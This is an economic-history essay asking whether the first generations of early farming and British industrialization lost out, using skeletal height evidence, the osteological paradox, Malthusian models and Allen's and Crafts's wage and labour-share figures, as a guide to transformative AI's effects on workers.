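# When the First Generations Lose: Early Farming, Industrialization and Transformative AI

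## What it means for an early generation to lose

Almost all of the world's present wealth depends on farming and industry, but the first people to farm or to live in an industrial country did not necessarily gain from the change. A change that enriches descendants might leave the people who live through its start no better off, or even worse off. Archaeologists ask whether this happened to early farmers, whose skeletons often show signs of poor health. Since the 1840s, when Friedrich Engels described manufacturers growing rich on the misery of English workers, historians have argued about whether it happened in industrial Britain. Economists now ask whether it will happen with artificial intelligence.

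The early generations are the people who live and work during the first decades of a transition or, for farming, the first centuries. Scholars who disagree about whether these generations lost are often using the same figures to answer different questions, so the measures need to be interpreted carefully.

### Three measures and one example

Output per worker is a country's total output, adjusted for inflation, divided by the number of people working. The real wage is money pay adjusted for prices. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, as opposed to profits and land rents. Take an invented country in which machines spread over forty years and prices rise by half:

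| | At the start | Forty years on |
|---|---|---|
| Money pay per worker, per year | £60 | £99 |
| Price level | 100 | 150 |
| Real wage | £60 | £66 |
| Output per worker, in money | £100 | £225 |
| Output per worker, adjusted for inflation | £100 | £150 |
| Labour share | 60% | 44% |

The real wage comes from dividing £99 by 1.5, and the labour share from dividing £99 by £225.

Workers spend their wages on things like bread and rent, while the economy as a whole also produces cloth and iron, and the two sets of prices can rise at different rates. This matters a good deal in the British case. Suppose that the prices of what workers buy rose by 65% while the prices of everything produced rose by 50%. The £99 wage would then buy exactly what £60 used to buy. The real consumption wage, which measures living standards, would be unchanged, but the real product wage, which measures what labour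 costs employers, would still have risen to £66.

### Four claims about losing

"The workers lost" can mean at least four things. The table supports one of them, refutes another and cannot settle the remaining two.

Losing may mean that workers' pay grew more slowly than output per worker. If pay rises by 10% while output per worker rises by 50%, the labour share falls, because that share is pay divided by output per worker. For Britain, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while the real wage rose by 12%, and he named the period after Engels. On those figures, the average worker of 1840 had fallen well behind the growth of the economy but still had a little more to spend than the worker of 1780.

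A stronger claim is that people became poorer than their parents. In the table they did not, at least on average, because £66 is more than £60. But this comparison can be made between children and their own parents or between whole generations, and recent American studies of the two kinds got very different results. *The Fading American Dream* (Chetty, Grusky and colleagues, 2016) compared children's household incomes at age 30 with those of their own parents at the same age. About 90% of the children born in 1940 had higher incomes than their parents, against 50% of those born in the 1980s. *Has Generational Progress Stalled* (Corinth and Larrimore, 2026) compared whole generations at ages 36 to 40, after taxes and benefits, and found that each had a higher income than the one before. The median household income of Millennials, born from 1981 to 1996, was 20% above that of Generation X.

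Both results can be true. Suppose three parents earned £30, £50 and £90, and their children, in the same order, earn £60, £45 and £80. The median, or middle, income has risen from £50 to £60, or 20%, but two of the three children earn less than their parents did. Corinth and Larrimore also use a different price index and include people born later, which accounts for some of the gap. Chetty and colleagues, however, report that their finding holds under other price indices and after allowing for taxes. They attribute most of the decline to how growth was distributed. Restoring the faster growth of the 1940s and 1950s, with today's distribution, would raise the share of children who out-earn their parents only to 62%. Keeping today's output but distributing it as it was for the 1940 cohort would raise the share to 80%.

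The third meaning is that people became poorer than they would have been without the change. Historical records alone can't settle this, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If population growth and a long war would have pushed real pay down to £50 a year in a country without machines, then the recorded £66 means the machines raised each worker's pay by £16. If pay would have risen to £70 anyway, the machines lowered it by £4. This problem arises for Britain, where some historians blame bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars for the stagnant wages. If they are right, industrialization may have been helping workers throughout the period when their wages stagnated. Judging whether a technology did harm requires this comparison, which is the hardest of the four to make.

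Finally, one group may lose while the average rises. Suppose ten of the invented country's 100 workers are hand weavers. Their real pay falls from £60 to £30, while everyone else's rises to £70. The average is still £66, and every line of the table stays the same. The weavers are incumbents, workers already in a trade when a machine begins to do its tasks. They can be ruined even if average pay never falls.

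### What wages leave out

Annual pay can rise because people work longer hours. *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) puts the English working year at roughly 2,500 hours in the mid-eighteenth century and 3,200 by the mid-nineteenth. If people in the invented country worked those hours, their 10% rise in yearly pay would be a 14% fall in hourly pay.

Health can move the other way. English life expectancy rose by about five years between 1760 and 1800 and then stalled. In *Optimism or pessimism*, Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021) combined wages, life expectancy, working time and income inequality in a single index of welfare. Before 1800, longer lives made up for falling real wages, but longer hours and wider inequality reduced welfare by about 0.3% a year. From 1800 to 1850 welfare grew by about 0.7% a year as wages recovered, though they do not regard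 the gain as substantial by 1850. Output per head, by contrast, had already risen slightly by 1800. An index like this depends on how it values a year of life or an hour of rest, and on which wage series it uses. Their real wage series falls before 1800, whereas Allen's rises by 0.39% a year over the same decades.

Risk is another omission. A young worker in the invented country who does not know which trade will be mechanized has a nine-in-ten chance of £70 and a one-in-ten chance of £30. The average is £66, but most people would accept a somewhat smaller certain income instead, and how much smaller depends on how strongly they dislike risk. If the worker values an income of *x* pounds at log *x*, which represents a mild dislike of risk, the gamble is worth about as much as a certain £64, still more than the old £60. If the worker values it at −1/*x*², which represents a stronger dislike,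 the gamble is worth about £58, and the worker would prefer the old economy.

Most long wage series follow adult men, who were seldom a family's only earners. *Beyond the male breadwinner* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2022) models the budgets of English working families from 1260 to 1850. Earlier research had shown that, from the Black Death to the Industrial Revolution, a labourer who found work on 250 days a year could keep a wife and three children at a standard contemporaries thought respectable. The 2022 paper calculates how many days each child would have had to work to make up the shortfall if the family had more children than that, or if the father died, deserted, fell ill or found no work. Families grew larger and such misfortunes became more common in early industrialization. More children could therefore go to work, and have shorter childhoods, without any change in the men's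 wages that these series record.

Family income has the opposite fault, since it rises when more members work. American women of the Silent Generation and the Baby Boom worked over 40% more hours in their late thirties than women of the generation before. Corinth and Larrimore find that those extra hours explain a substantial part of the Baby Boomers' income gain.

### Why a lifetime is the right unit

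A comparison between two dates also ignores the years between them. Suppose real pay in the invented country drops from £60 to £50 for twenty years, then rises to £66 for the next twenty. The end points match the table. But someone who works through all forty years earns £2,320, less than the £2,400 they would have earned had pay stayed at £60, even though they retire on higher pay than at the start. Someone who begins work in the twenty-first year misses the low-pay period, while a worker with ten years left at the start earns £50 until retirement. It is therefore more useful to follow each cohort, the people born or entering work in the same years, over their whole lives.

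Few countries have the records to compare lifetime earnings across generations. *Lifetime Earnings in the United States over Six Decades* (Guvenen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) uses social security records to add up what people earned between the ages of 25 and 55. The median man's lifetime earnings fell by 10% to 19% between the cohort that turned 25 in 1967 and the one that did so in 1983. Later cohorts of men started on lower pay and never caught up. The median woman's lifetime earnings rose by 22% to 33% between the 1957 and 1983 cohorts, from a very low base. The range for men reflects two price indexes, one giving a loss of $136,400 over a working life and the other $283,650. The study excludes anyone who worked in fewer than 16 of the years between 25 and 55, so it may miss people whom the changes drove out of work altogether.

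Some harm takes a long time to appear. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, studied Americans who came of age in the deep recession of the early 1980s and found that their death rates did not rise above those of luckier cohorts until their late thirties. In the discussion-paper version, *Socioeconomic Decline and Death*, they attribute the extra deaths to causes such as heart disease, liver disease and drug overdoses, and find that the gap was still widening at age 50. A survey of the same people at 25 would have found little harm beyond a bad job market. A recession is much smaller than an industrial revolution, but the delay is a reason to be cautious about judging a transition in its first few years.

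### Transformative AI and the cases to compare it with

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term spread through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has used it since 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy complained that readers kept taking the term to mean something smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. The definition specifies the size of the effect, but not how the technology works or who gains from it.

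*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold for transformative AI at growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour, machines and land does not account for. The Industrial Revolution just meets this threshold. In Allen's accounts for Britain, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.19% a year in 1760–1800 to 0.69% in 1800–1830, a multiple of 3.6, and the real wage did not grow at all in that second period. Britain's initial growth rate was very low, so the same multiple today would mean far faster growth.

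The agenda lists nine "Grand Challenges" for research, including economic growth, income distribution and safety risks. The last is transition dynamics, which covers how an economy moves from its present institutions to ones that suit the new technology, and what can go wrong on the way, such as sudden mass unemployment. Much other work starts after that transition. In their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a September 2025 conference to start by assuming that the technology already exists.

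The economists who organized Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by sixteen Nobel laureates, worry most about speed. The statement warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Anton Korinek, an organizer on leave at the AI company Anthropic, argues that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. A faster transition can also shorten the losses, however. If the bad stretch in the invented country lasted five years instead of twenty, a worker who lived through all forty years would earn £2,560, more than the £2,400. A worker with ten years left would still lose, earning £580 instead of £600, and would have had less warning.

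Three past transitions have left enough evidence to test such possibilities. Researchers have studied them closely partly because they suspected losses, so the three cases can show how an early generation comes to lose but not how often this happens. Early farming is the longest case. It left no wage records, but bones show changes in health across hundreds of generations. Britain was the first country to industrialize and is the best documented, with evidence on wages, prices, heights, the fate of particular trades and the government's response over a long period. Korinek, in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, considers the passage from a Malthusian economy, in which population growth absorbs every gain, to an industrial one particularly relevant to AI. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe and Russia was a change of institutions rather than technology. It is included because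 it took years instead of generations, it happened in countries with modern statistics, and many of the people who lived through it can still report how it turned out.

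## The health of the first farmers

Everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants until about 12,000 years ago, when people in the Middle East began to farm. People in China and elsewhere later began farming independently. Farming fed far more people from the same land, and populations grew. But when archaeologists compared skeletons from before and after the change, they found that the farmers were often shorter and had more signs of illness in childhood. Scholars had earlier taken the population growth as a sign that farmers were healthier than foragers.

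### What bones and teeth record

Most of the evidence concerns childhood. A child who is underfed or often ill grows less, and may never catch up. Researchers therefore use adult height, estimated from the length of the leg or arm bones, as a record of early health. Historians of industrial Britain also use height this way. But height also runs in families. Inherited differences explain about 80% of the variation in height within many modern populations, according to a 2021 preprint by Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of prehistoric stature variation*.

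Hunger, disease or weaning in childhood can also interrupt the growth of tooth enamel, leaving a thin band that is still visible in the adult. Some skulls have porous patches on the vault or in the roof of the eye sockets, where the bone marrow expanded in response to infection, malnutrition or chronic disease. Anaemia is a common explanation, though genes may contribute too. *Ancient DNA suggests anaemia and low bone mineral density* (2023) found that early farmers had the lowest average genetic scores for both haemoglobin and bone density of any prehistoric period, but it compared only 22 of them with eight earlier foragers. Tooth decay is easier to interpret. Bacteria turn starch into acid, so cavities show a diet heavy in cereals, though that is not quite the same as poor health.

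Bones seldom reveal what a person died of. An infection that kills within days leaves no trace on them.

### The evidence of decline

The modern debate began with *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a 1984 volume edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos. Health declined in 19 of the 21 societies it covered. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert et al., 2011), a review that Armelagos co-wrote, examined the studies of height published since. In most of them, people became shorter as they relied more on farming, and the pattern appeared on several continents and at very different dates. The suggested causes include seasonal hunger, dependence on a single crop that lacked essential nutrients, and infections that spread in crowded settlements.

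A count of studies gives each one the same weight and does not measure the size of the loss. It also does not separate the effects of farming from those of the changes that came with it. Mummert pointed out in an Emory University article by Clark (2011), *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health*, that crops may only have supplemented seafood in some societies on the North American coasts. Settling in one place could have reduced height there, with agriculture contributing little. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) also lists exceptions, including places where height held steady or rose. Some of these involved wet rice, which yields more food but takes a lot of work.

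Changes in height are also harder to interpret in Europe, because farming arrived there largely with migrants. If the newcomers were genetically shorter than the foragers they replaced, average height would fall even if every child was as well fed as before. Ancient DNA suggests that this happened. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) found that hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that estimated genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

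Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by using bones and DNA from the same people. The published version, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), covers 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. The researchers gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on height as measured in modern Europeans. They then compared the height predicted by the score with the height estimated from the person's bones. Relative to this prediction, people of the Neolithic, the period in which farming began, were 3.82 cm shorter than the earlier foragers. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. After a further adjustment for ancestry across the whole genome, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and one at least that large would appear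 by chance about 12% of the time.

Neither estimate is clearly better. In the preprint's sample of 160 people, the polygenic score explained only about 4% of the variation in height. Adjusting for such a weak predictor leaves most inherited differences in place, which is a reason to adjust for ancestry as well. But farming arrived in Europe with people of different ancestry, so that adjustment may also remove some of the effect of farming. The preprint also had only 24 foragers, spread over some 30,000 years. A loss of 3 or 4 cm is a reasonable estimate for Europe, though the data are compatible with a much smaller loss. Earlier studies, which did not adjust for genes, put the drop at around 10 cm in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean.

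### Where the timing does not fit

If farming made people shorter, the decline should begin when farming does. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, tested this with 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. They sorted the skeletons by date instead of labelling each one a forager or a farmer, since many people were both. Across the whole sample, height was already falling before most regions took up farming, and it reached its lowest point between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. The regions differed a good deal:

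| Region | How farming began | What happened to height |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | Local plants and animals, over millennia | Men's fell from about 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then held steady; women's changed little |
| China | Local crops, over millennia | Steady, except for a fall among women in the last 3,000 years |
| Southern Europe | Arrived from outside 8,000 to 7,500 years ago | Fell from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then held steady |
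| Central Europe | Arrived with migrants from the Balkans | Rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago |
| Northern Europe | Arrived late, with much herding | Rose from about 7,000 years ago |
| Nile Valley | Arrived from the Levant about 7,500 years ago | No clear trend |
| South Asia | A mixture of local and foreign species | Fell throughout the last 10,000 years |

Stock and colleagues tentatively suggest that body size was more stable where people domesticated local species slowly and kept hunting and gathering for a long time. The Levant is their most important case, but it can also be read another way. Foragers there were settling down and gathering wild grain as early as 20,000 years ago, when men's height began to fall. If settled life and a narrower diet caused the harm, it would have started well before farming began.

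The rise in central Europe may not contradict the earlier studies. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast Europe, found stunted growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. A trend line that begins at about the time the farmers arrive would mainly show the recovery. Stock and colleagues also warn that migration could account for some of their regional trends, which they could not rule out because they lacked DNA from most of the skeletons.

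### The osteological paradox

In 1992 James Wood and colleagues argued in *The Osteological Paradox* that unhealthy-looking skeletons can come from a healthier population. Illness takes time to mark a bone or tooth, so someone who dies soon after falling ill leaves an unmarked skeleton, whereas someone who survives may carry the mark for life.

Two hypothetical villages each have 100 children, 60 of whom catch the same disease. In the first, 50 of the sick children die before the disease can mark their teeth, and the other 10 recover with marked teeth. In the second, 10 die and 50 recover with marked teeth. The first village ends up with 50 adults, 20% of whom have marked teeth, and the second with 90 adults, 56% of whom do. An archaeologist who compared the adult skeletons would conclude that the second village was much sicker, although far fewer of its children died.

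Wood and colleagues identified three sources of the problem, which McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) review in *From Optimism to Opportunity*. First, people differ in frailty in ways their skeletons do not show, so a child whose bones have no marks of a disease may have escaped it or died of it at once. Second, a cemetery contains only the people who died at each age, who were probably sicker than those who lived on. Third, populations grow and shrink. A growing population has more children and so buries more of them, which lowers the average age at death in its cemeteries even if nobody's chances of survival have changed. This matters for early farmers because their numbers were growing.

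The paradox applies to height too. If small, sickly children were more likely to survive among farmers than among foragers, the average adult farmer would be shorter even if farming had not stunted anyone. The DNA comparison does not rule this out, because it corrects for genes but not for who survived.

Researchers can test this objection by checking whether people with marks died younger than their neighbours. If the marks belonged mainly to the toughest survivors, people with marks should have lived longer. McFadden and colleagues describe a study of Ancestral Puebloans, farmers of the American Southwest, in which people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. In medieval London, people whose bone lesions had healed had higher survival than those whose lesions were still active when they died. But among children in medieval Ireland, more marks went with longer survival, so the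 same mark can mean different things in different places. These examples also come from populations that lived long after farming began.

McFadden and colleagues complain that most researchers mention the paradox and then interpret their skeletons as they would have done anyway. They propose simulations in which people fall ill, recover or die, and leave skeletons behind. Researchers could then test which combinations of birth rates, death rates and frailty would produce the cemeteries that archaeologists dig up. This could rule out some combinations, though it would not identify the true one.

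Reliable death rates would help more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, looked for them in a survey of the evidence, *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* Child mortality seems to have been similar before farming and for most of the time since. Estimates from skeletons put prehistoric life expectancy at about 20 years, but recent hunter-gatherers have lived to about 35 on average, much like Swedes in the eighteenth century. A paper that Karnofsky cites argues that these estimates must be biased, because they imply that prehistoric people at age 45 died at more than seven times the rate of recent foragers. That gap is wider than the one between recent foragers and captive chimpanzees. If the low figures were right, lives may have become longer after the change to farming, and the paradox would seriously threaten the case for decline. Karnofsky says he might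 then conclude that health had been slowly improving throughout history.

For now, the paradox is a good reason not to read a rise in enamel defects or skull lesions as an equal rise in disease. It does not show that farmers were healthier, which would require evidence that more of them survived. Nobody has produced that evidence for the first farmers.

### Why people farmed anyway

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) tested the obvious explanation, that farming produced more food for less work. He estimated how many calories an hour of work brought in, using archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. According to the Associated Press (2011), he concluded that farming yielded only about three-fifths as much food as foraging. Skeletons alone cannot show whether farming was more productive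 because, as Bowles wrote in New Scientist (2011), the first farmers might have been unhealthy from living close to one another and to their animals, even if their technology was better.

Studies of living people give a different result. In research reported by UC Santa Barbara, people who combined farming with foraging obtained two to three times as much food energy per hour as hunter-gatherers. The two findings are compatible because Bowles estimated the returns from the cereals that the first farmers had, whereas today's crops are the product of thousands of years of selection.

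If farming produced no more food for the same work, it must have had other attractions. One was storage, since a granary could carry a family through a bad season. Another was property, since a person who clears and sows a field needs to keep the harvest, which is difficult in a group that expects everyone to share food. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, argue that a few settled groups of hunter-gatherers already recognized private possession and became the first farmers. Crops and herds suited them because both were easier to claim and defend than wild food. On this account, farming could benefit the people who adopted it first even though it was no more productive. However, Bowles said of the total effort involved that "it was not a bargain" (quoted in WGBH, *Why humans took up farming*, 2013).

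Farmers also had more children. A settled mother can have her next baby sooner than one who must carry a small child from camp to camp. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), a study of the central Mediterranean, found evidence that fertility and population rose and bodies became smaller as farming arrived. It proposes that these changes are connected, because energy a body spends on pregnancy or fighting infection is not available for growth. If so, small stature was partly a result of larger families rather than hunger, though it was still a loss for the people concerned.

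Larger families gave farming groups an advantage over their neighbours, whether or not their members lived better. A group that kept foraging might have been healthier, but farmers would have outnumbered it. A Santa Fe Institute (2011) statement on Bowles's work attributes the early success of farming to its "social, military, and demographic advantages."

### More food, but no more for each person

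The English economist Thomas Malthus explained in 1798 why a larger food supply need not make anyone better off. When people have more than they need to survive, more of their children live and the population grows. The amount of land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less food than the last. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again.

Suppose that a valley's foragers produce 10 × √*N* units of food a year, where *N* is the number of people, and that the population stays level when each person has one unit. A hundred people then produce 100 units. Now suppose that farming doubles what any given number of people can produce, to 20 × √*N*:

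| | People | Total food | Food per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Just after the change to farming | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| After the population has adjusted | 400 | 400 | 1.0 |
| If people also have children closer together | 625 | 500 | 0.8 |
| The 625 people go back to foraging | 625 | 250 | 0.4 |

Total food quadruples by the third row, yet each person has only as much as the foragers had. The early generations in this example benefit, because they have twice as much to eat as their parents did, but their descendants lose the gain. Malthus's mechanism can therefore explain why farming brought no lasting improvement, but not why the first farmers would have been worse off.

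One possible explanation is shorter gaps between births, which allow a population to keep growing on less food per person, in this case until each person has only 0.8 units. Another is that early farming returned less food per hour than foraging, as Bowles estimates, in which case there was no initial bonus. A third is disease, which can harm people's health even when they are adequately fed.

The last row shows why later farmers could not simply return to foraging. Foraging supported 100 people in comfort, but it would give 625 people half of what they get from farming. The population growth that ruled out a return was very slow. Karnofsky cites estimates of about 4 million people in the world in 10,000 BCE and about 10 million by 7000 BCE, a growth rate of 0.03% a year, or less than 1% in a generation.

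### How long the losses lasted

In Europe the recovery took thousands of years. Marciniak and colleagues found that, compared with the Neolithic, height relative to the genetic prediction was 1.95 cm greater in the Copper Age, 2.70 cm greater in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm greater in the Iron Age. That would make up most of the original loss, though the preprint's sample included only seven people from the Iron Age. In the central Mediterranean, height was lowest about 6,500 years ago and then recovered, but the South Asian skeletons show no recovery.

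Milk may have helped to end the losses in central and northern Europe. Most human adults cannot digest lactose, the sugar in fresh milk, but a genetic variant that allows adults to digest it spread in these regions. Stock and colleagues found that heights rose in roughly the same period. They suggest that milk supplied energy where crops were unreliable, along with a hormone that promotes growth. However, northern Europeans grew taller mainly between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, before the strongest selection for the variant, which came within the last 3,000 years. Migration is an alternative explanation for the increase in height, because the herders who came from the eastern steppe in the Bronze Age were genetically predisposed to be tall.

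Height also measures only part of how well people lived. Karnofsky guesses that farming made life noticeably worse for the average person and that clear improvement came only with the Industrial Revolution. His reasons are partly about health but mostly about power. He supposes that around three-quarters of people before farming lived in nomadic groups without formal rulers, and that settled societies had more hierarchy, more slavery and perhaps twice the rate of violent death. Karnofsky makes clear that these are rough impressions, and the survey's summary table marks mental health, the treatment of children, working time and happiness as unknown.

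The argument about power also has a timing problem. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, find that large and lasting differences in wealth appeared only at the end of the Neolithic, at least four millennia after farming began. They think a culture of aggressive egalitarianism may have prevented such differences until new farming technologies made material wealth more valuable relative to labour, and the first states concentrated power. If they are right, much of the inequality that people associate with agriculture affected the first farmers' distant descendants rather than the first farmers themselves.

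It is hard to identify a first cohort of farmers who were worse off. The Neolithic skeletons in the European DNA study span about 3,600 years, or more than 140 generations, so they cannot show what happened in the first few centuries. In the Levant and China, the change to farming was so gradual that nobody lived through more than a small part of it. A 3.8 cm fall in average height over 2,000 years would be about half a millimetre per generation, too little for any parent to notice.

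The idea fits better where farming arrived from outside. Farming spread through southern Europe in about 500 years, and some foragers there took it up. A family that did could have changed its diet, work and exposure to disease within one lifetime. But people elsewhere had already been farming for thousands of years, so these foragers were the first farmers only in their own region.

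## British wages during industrialization

Industrial Britain left wage books, price lists and tax returns, so historians can date gains and losses to within a decade, rather than the millennium typical for early farmers, who left little besides their bones. Historians still disagree about how British workers fared. In Allen's account, new technology enriched the owners of capital for decades before it raised wages, and economists worried about AI often cite his account as a warning. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reworks the figures with newer data and concludes that economists who want an example of technology rapidly cutting labour's share of income "must look elsewhere".

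### Output grew and wages did not

The gap that Allen found between 1780 and 1840, when output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%, later narrowed. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Over the full 120 years that makes 177% and 150%, so wages eventually made up most of the lost ground, though few of the people who had lost it lived to benefit. The annual growth rates show when the gap opened:

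| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Average real wages in Britain did not rise between 1800 and 1830, while output per worker grew by a fifth.

To find out who received the difference, Allen multiplied the average wage by the number of workers, and the average rent by the area of farmland. He counted the rest of national income as profit. By this estimate, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, and returned to its old level around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

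Profit is calculated here as a remainder, so any error in the wage or output estimates carries over into it. Business records provide a partial check, and they show a much smaller rise than the calculation does. Cotton firms earned returns of 9% to 13% around 1800, and woollen firms earned 12% to 16% in the 1850s. Allen argues that half of the woollen firms' capital was credit to customers, and that the return on their buildings and machinery must have been higher than the average. This adjustment raises the woollen figure above 20%.

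### How better technology can hold wages down

Allen's explanation has two parts. One is that employers could not easily substitute capital for labour, or labour for capital. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. If it equals 1, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads employers to use about 10% more capital per worker. Allen puts the British figure in 1810 at about 0.2, so the same rise would add only about 2%.

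Suppose that a new method lets each worker do 10% more work. The extra work needs extra looms and sheds, and at first there are none. With an elasticity of 0.2, and leaving land aside, an economy that starts with an output of 100 goes through these stages:

| | Before | New method, same capital | Capital has also grown by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 107 | 110 |
| Wages | 75 | 72 | 82.5 |
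| Profits | 25 | 35 | 27.5 |
| Labour share | 75% | 67% | 75% |

The number of workers stays the same, so each worker's pay changes in proportion to the wages row. Labour has in effect become more plentiful and capital scarcer, so the owners of capital can charge more for it. If the elasticity were 1, wages would rise to about 81 straight away, before the investment.

The other part of the explanation concerns where the investment came from. Household budgets suggest that workers, on average, saved nothing. All saving therefore came out of profits and rents:

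*I* = (sₖφₖ + sₜφₜ) × *Y*

*I* is investment and *Y* is national income. φₖ and φₜ are the shares of profits and rents in national income, and sₖ and sₜ are the fractions of their income that capitalists and landowners save. Allen fitted the equation to the years from 1770 to 1913 and found that capitalists saved 19.6% of their income and landowners 13.8%. In his data for the 1780s, profits were 23.3% of national income and rents 21.4%, which gives investment of 7.5% of national income. By the 1840s, profits were 38.5% and rents 12.5%, which gives 9.3%.

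New technology raises profits, the owners invest part of the extra profit, and in time there is enough capital for wages to rise in step with output. Britain reached that point around the mid-nineteenth century. Allen believes the squeeze on wages was unavoidable, because income had to shift towards property owners before they would save enough to equip the new industries. His conclusion depends on a model that leaves out foreign lending and public investment, either of which might have supplied some of the capital.

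Allen gives reasons for an elasticity as low as 0.2, even though Britain is famous for replacing workers with machines. Much investment went into housing and infrastructure for the growing towns, and each new urban job needed a certain amount of both, regardless of wages. Many trades also had only one way of working. In the 1760s, English weavers earned far more than Indian weavers but used much the same kind of loom. Power looms later widened the choice, but only a few industries mechanized early.

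Allen then simulated the economy from 1770 to 1913. Simulated output matches the historical record because he chose the rate of technical progress to fit it. He also set the income shares for 1770 and 1860 in advance. He did not set the shares for the years in between, yet the simulated wage still stagnates and then turns upward at about the right time. The simulated profit rate doubles between 1800 and 1840 and then levels off, as it does in his data. The fit is looser after 1860, probably because trade, emigration and foreign investment, which the model omits, mattered more by then. The model also assumes that workers' skills did not improve and that employers pay workers what the last one hired adds to output, so bargaining has no effect.

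Two further simulations test the causes. If technical progress stays at its pre-industrial rate, the economy does not grow and inequality does not change. If technical progress is rapid but the population does not grow, wages rise almost as fast as output, without the pause, because the extra capital no longer has to equip a growing workforce.

These results show that scarce capital could have caused the pause, but they don't show that it did. The low elasticity is based on Allen's assumption that labour's share of income fell from 68% to 58% between 1770 and 1860. If that share did not fall, the model needs to be recalibrated and there is less for it to explain.

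### Did labour's share fall?

Crafts kept Allen's wages but compared them with newer output figures. These came from Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who in 2015 had published annual estimates of British output and of the prices of everything the country produced, which Allen did not have. Crafts also corrected the older comparison. Under Allen's own method, output per worker rose 39% between 1780 and 1840 instead of 46%, and under Allen's own price index, real wages rose 18% instead of 12%. Those two corrections alone cut the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

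The new series, with 1770 set at 100, are as follows:

| | Output per worker | Real consumption wage | Real product wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% |
| 1780 | 104.0 | 105.2 | 97.0 | 56.8% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% |
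| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2% |

Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker grew by only 15.9%, and the real consumption wage grew slightly less, by 11.6%.

The labour share is *wL*/*pY*, where *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price level of everything produced and *Y* real output. This equals (*w*/*p*) ÷ (*Y*/*L*), the real product wage divided by output per worker. Between 1770 and 1850 the real product wage rose by 65.3% and output per worker by 54.3%, so the labour share grew by a factor of 1.653/1.543, or about 7%, from 61% to 65%. Crafts's text dates these two increases from 1780, but the index they come from starts in 1770. From 1780, when the labour share was low, it rose by about 15% to 1850, but by 1860 it was back to 60%. Crafts would move the term Engels' pause to the late eighteenth century, when the labour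 share did fall for a time.

Profits still rose in this version, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but the gain came from landowners' rents, which fell from 22% to 8.5%.

Living standards still paused between 1790 and 1830. Crafts's consumption wage was 109.3 in 1790 and 114.3 in 1830, so a worker whose career spanned those forty years saw average pay rise by less than 5%, whereas one who worked from 1820 to 1860 saw it rise by 39%. Between 1800 and 1830 the product wage, which reflects employers' labour costs, rose by 19%, while the consumption wage, which reflects workers' living standards, rose by 5%. The two diverged because cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper, and workers spent much of their money on other things.

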